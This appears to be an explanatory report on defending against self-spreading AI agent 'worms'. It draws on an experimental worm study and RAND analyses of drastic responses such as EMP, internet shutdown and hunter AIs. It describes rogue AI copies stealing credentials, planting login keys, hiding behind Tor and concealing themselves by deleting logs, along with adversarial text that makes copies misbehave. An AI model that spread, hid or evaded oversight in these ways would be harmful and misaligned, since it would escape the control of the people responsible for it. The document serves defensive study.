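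Owners are also slow to fix flaws. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting a newly published flaw. If organisations fix the same share of the remaining flaws each day, they would have fixed about 6% after five days.

Guan and colleagues want defenders to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. AI could help them test their own networks by attacking them, or feed programs malformed input until something breaks. The researchers also recommend automatic checks that a reported flaw is real and that its patch works, along with forecasts of how long patches will take, which defenders could compare with the speed of a worm. The experimental worm took five days to reach half its network, which would allow some time to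 respond, but the researchers expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

AI programs can already find and patch some software flaws. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, they found 86% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 68%, averaging 45 minutes and $152 per task. But a patch protects nobody until owners install it, and a hospital may first have to test it and find a time to switch off medical equipment. If owners don't install fixes any sooner, finding flaws faster could help a worm that reads security advisories.

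### Separating networks and changing passwords

Separating a network into sections limits the damage from unfixed weaknesses. If the 33 machines of the experimental network had been split into three unconnected sections of 11, a worm that started in one section could have infected at most 11 machines, whatever methods it used. Real sections usually need some connections, though, and a copy could cross between them by taking over a machine or stealing a password that has access to both sides.

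Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero trust", in which users and machines must prove their identity and permission for every request, even inside the network. Another suggestion is to remove software that a machine doesn't need. Removing a program may also remove a weakness, which would lower *k* in the calculation above.

A network's owner can take these steps without a court order or help from abroad. Redesigning a large network can take months, but disconnecting part of it may take only minutes. Disconnection interrupts any work that depended on the connection. It can also delay the fixes, as happened with the Morris worm.

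Copies that already have passwords may not need a software flaw. The experimental worm tried stolen passwords on one machine after another and added its own login keys to each one it captured, so changing one password would not keep it out. An organisation would have to remove the added keys and change passwords everywhere at about the same time, because a copy still running on one machine might steal the new ones. This could also leave staff without access for a while.

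### Cutting off computing power and money

Companies that supply AI models, computers or payment services can close the accounts that copies use. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that was using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts involved and notified the organisations affected.

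A ban like this can stop copies that rely on the company's model, but not copies that run their own. Guan and colleagues point out that a future worm could run an open model on captured machines and also steal customers' access keys to commercial services. Closing the customers' accounts would weaken such a worm but not stop it.

Cloud companies mostly verify payment details for ordinary accounts, and could check new customers more thoroughly. Payment services could require AI agents to register before moving more than a certain amount, and apply the same rule when an agent exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges with no company in charge might ignore such rules, but larger platforms, which can handle more money, would be more likely to comply. These measures would not affect copies on hijacked machines.

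A provider could suspend a suspicious customer's login or slow down the GPUs on limited evidence, and cut the power, network connection or cooling only if the evidence became strong. A physical switch would be safer than a software one against an agent that is good at breaking into software. The copies could recover by moving to another provider, perhaps one that ignores complaints, as the bulletproof hosts used by botnets do.

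### Finding the copies

A provider can't cut off a copy it hasn't found. The experimental worm was fairly easy to detect, because its copies contacted one another through unusual ports, reused passwords and added login keys. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so it didn't encrypt its messages, vary its code or disguise its processor use. They warn that an attacker could have the same model plan how to conceal the worm, for example by deleting logs or imitating normal traffic.

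Defenders can also use the size of model files to detect or delay copies. A data centre can limit how much data leaves it each day. With a limit of 20 GB, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 100 days, and its owner might have released a better one by then. A small model compressed to 20 GB could still leave in a day, and the limit would make no difference once a model was public.

Unusual processor use is harder to interpret because legitimate AI programs also use GPUs heavily. Suppose 20 of 10,000 GPU machines are running copies, and a detector flags 90% of those machines and 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 18 machines and wrongly flag about 100, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. A provider that cut the power after every alarm would mostly shut down innocent customers.

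Decoys should cause fewer false alarms, since ordinary users have little reason to touch a fake server or password file. In one set of tests, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. More capable agents might learn to recognise them, but checking every target would take time.

Copies could also hide a reasoning node behind Tor, a volunteer network that conceals a server's location by passing its traffic through several relays. Defenders can run many relays and look for patterns in the traffic. One researcher estimated that a month of this would cost about $80,000 and give a 90% chance of finding a particular hidden server. A police force could afford that, but the copies might have moved the node by then.

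### Exploiting a flaw that all copies share

Researchers can make language models misbehave by giving them carefully designed text. If one such text made every copy of a model stop working or reveal where the others were, defenders might not need to find each copy separately. Of all the measures against leaderless copies, this would come closest to the reach of a server seizure.

Finding the right text may take hundreds or thousands of attempts, with the model's response to each one guiding the next. Defenders are unlikely to get that many chances with a copy they meet on a network. But if the copy uses a public model that they can identify, they can download the same model and experiment in a laboratory.

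Defenders would then have to get the copies to read the text, which means predicting where the copies will look. If a worm consults public security advisories, defenders could hide the text there, but it could also mislead people or the AI programs that other defenders use. Copies could protect themselves by rewording what they read before acting on it, screening it with a second model or switching to a different model. Such an attack would probably be most useful inside a tightly controlled network where the copies had few sources of information.

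### Emergency measures on a global scale

Measures aimed at single machines or companies might be too slow if copies had spread worldwide and threatened large numbers of people. Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, a US research organisation. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect.

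The first defence is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which would create high voltages in wires on the ground. At the pulse's maximum strength, even a one-centimetre antenna could pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a metal-sided building without windows would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the computers running the AI.

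One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own nuclear weapons. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met, and that defenders who knew which data centres to target would do better to cut the power there.

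The second option is to shut down the internet. Networks constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the largest operators withdrew these announcements at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. However, many of those operators are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.

Attacking the directory of domain names would work more slowly. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the 13 root servers at the top of the directory, which have nearly 2,000 copies worldwide. Even if all of them stopped, other servers would keep using stored records, and most searches for a name would fail only after about a day. An AI could still connect by numerical address.

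Governments could also physically disconnect the internet. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. The shutdown would also harm hospitals, banks and emergency services.

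A shutdown would also affect some copies much more than others. Copies on weak machines would lose access to any reasoning node they reached over the internet, while a copy with its own model could keep attacking machines on its local network. All copies could reconnect when the internet came back, so owners would have to clean and patch their machines before then. Few owners did so during Code Red's twelve-day pause, even though they could still download the patch.

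The third option is to release a specialised AI against the rogue one, such as a "hunter/killer" program that searches for hostile agents and disables them. This would be more targeted than the other two options, but Vermeer regards it as speculative and warns that people could also lose control of the hunter. Even Welchia, which was far simpler than an AI agent, did significant damage.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. His study is preliminary, and he deliberately leaves out local measures such as separating networks or cutting power to a data centre, so his conclusion doesn't apply to them.

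### Choosing a response before the cause is known

Governments might have to act before they knew that AI copies were responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which current and former officials and policy analysts played senior advisers to the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

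The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to prepare for a conflict with China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the response they needed the following week.

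The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they had no detailed list of which systems to disconnect first, and doubted that the government could shut down selected machines quickly. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and similar equipment. Players in every run also wanted a way to counterattack the AI agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

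Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what decision-makers would want to know and have available, so it can't show whether any of these responses would work. The scenario also gave the correct answer after a week. A real investigation could take longer or remain inconclusive, especially if the copies used a public model that anyone could have released.

### How these measures compare with seizing a server

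The table compares the main measures with a server seizure. The speeds are rough judgements, and most of these measures have never been used against AI copies outside a laboratory.

| Measure | Who can use it | Speed | Reach | Cost and harm to others | How the attacker could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a command server | Police and courts, with registries and hosting firms | Often months to prepare, then hours | Every bot that depends on it | Usually low if defenders choose the right targets | Build a new server |
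| Patching | Software makers and machine owners | Days to months | One weakness at a time | Low, apart from testing and downtime | Use another weakness |
| Separating networks | Network owners | Minutes to disconnect, months to redesign | One network | Interrupts work across the connection | Capture a machine or password with access to both sides |
| Revoking passwords and accounts | Organisations and service providers | Hours, once they find the accounts | One organisation or provider | Locks out some legitimate users | Steal or open other accounts |
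| Cutting off GPUs | Owners and cloud companies | Minutes, once they find the machines | Copies that run on or rely on those GPUs | Mistakes shut down innocent customers | Use other GPUs |
| Exploiting a shared flaw | Probably a few expert teams | Unknown | Perhaps every copy of one model | May disrupt legitimate AI programs | Screen text or switch models |
| Shutting down the internet | Governments and network operators in many countries | About a day for domain names, longer for cables | Most long-distance traffic | Severe worldwide disruption | Use remaining links or wait |
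| Electromagnetic pulse | A nuclear-armed state | Unknown, because of the pauses between explosions | About 100,000 square kilometres per explosion | Widespread power failures and a risk of nuclear war | Use protected machines and backups |

Seizing a command server lets a small group of defenders act once for everyone whose machine is infected. Patching machines and separating networks require action from thousands of owners, many of whom may do nothing. But those owners can start before an attack, without knowing who might carry it out, and the same work protects them from ordinary criminals.

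Several partial measures may also succeed together where each would fail alone. Suppose each reasoning node would set up an average of three more before defenders removed it. Patching reduces the number of suitable targets by 40%, separation halves the number a node can reach, and faster detection shortens its life by a third. On their own, these measures would leave 1.8, 1.5 and 2 successors per node, so the number of nodes would still grow. Together they would leave

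3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.6,

and the population would shrink.

The multiplication assumes that the measures don't overlap. If owners mostly patched machines that separation had already put out of reach, patching would add little. The figure is also an average for networks that have taken all three measures. In a large network that had taken none of them, each node would still produce three successors, and copies from that network could keep reinfecting the protected ones.
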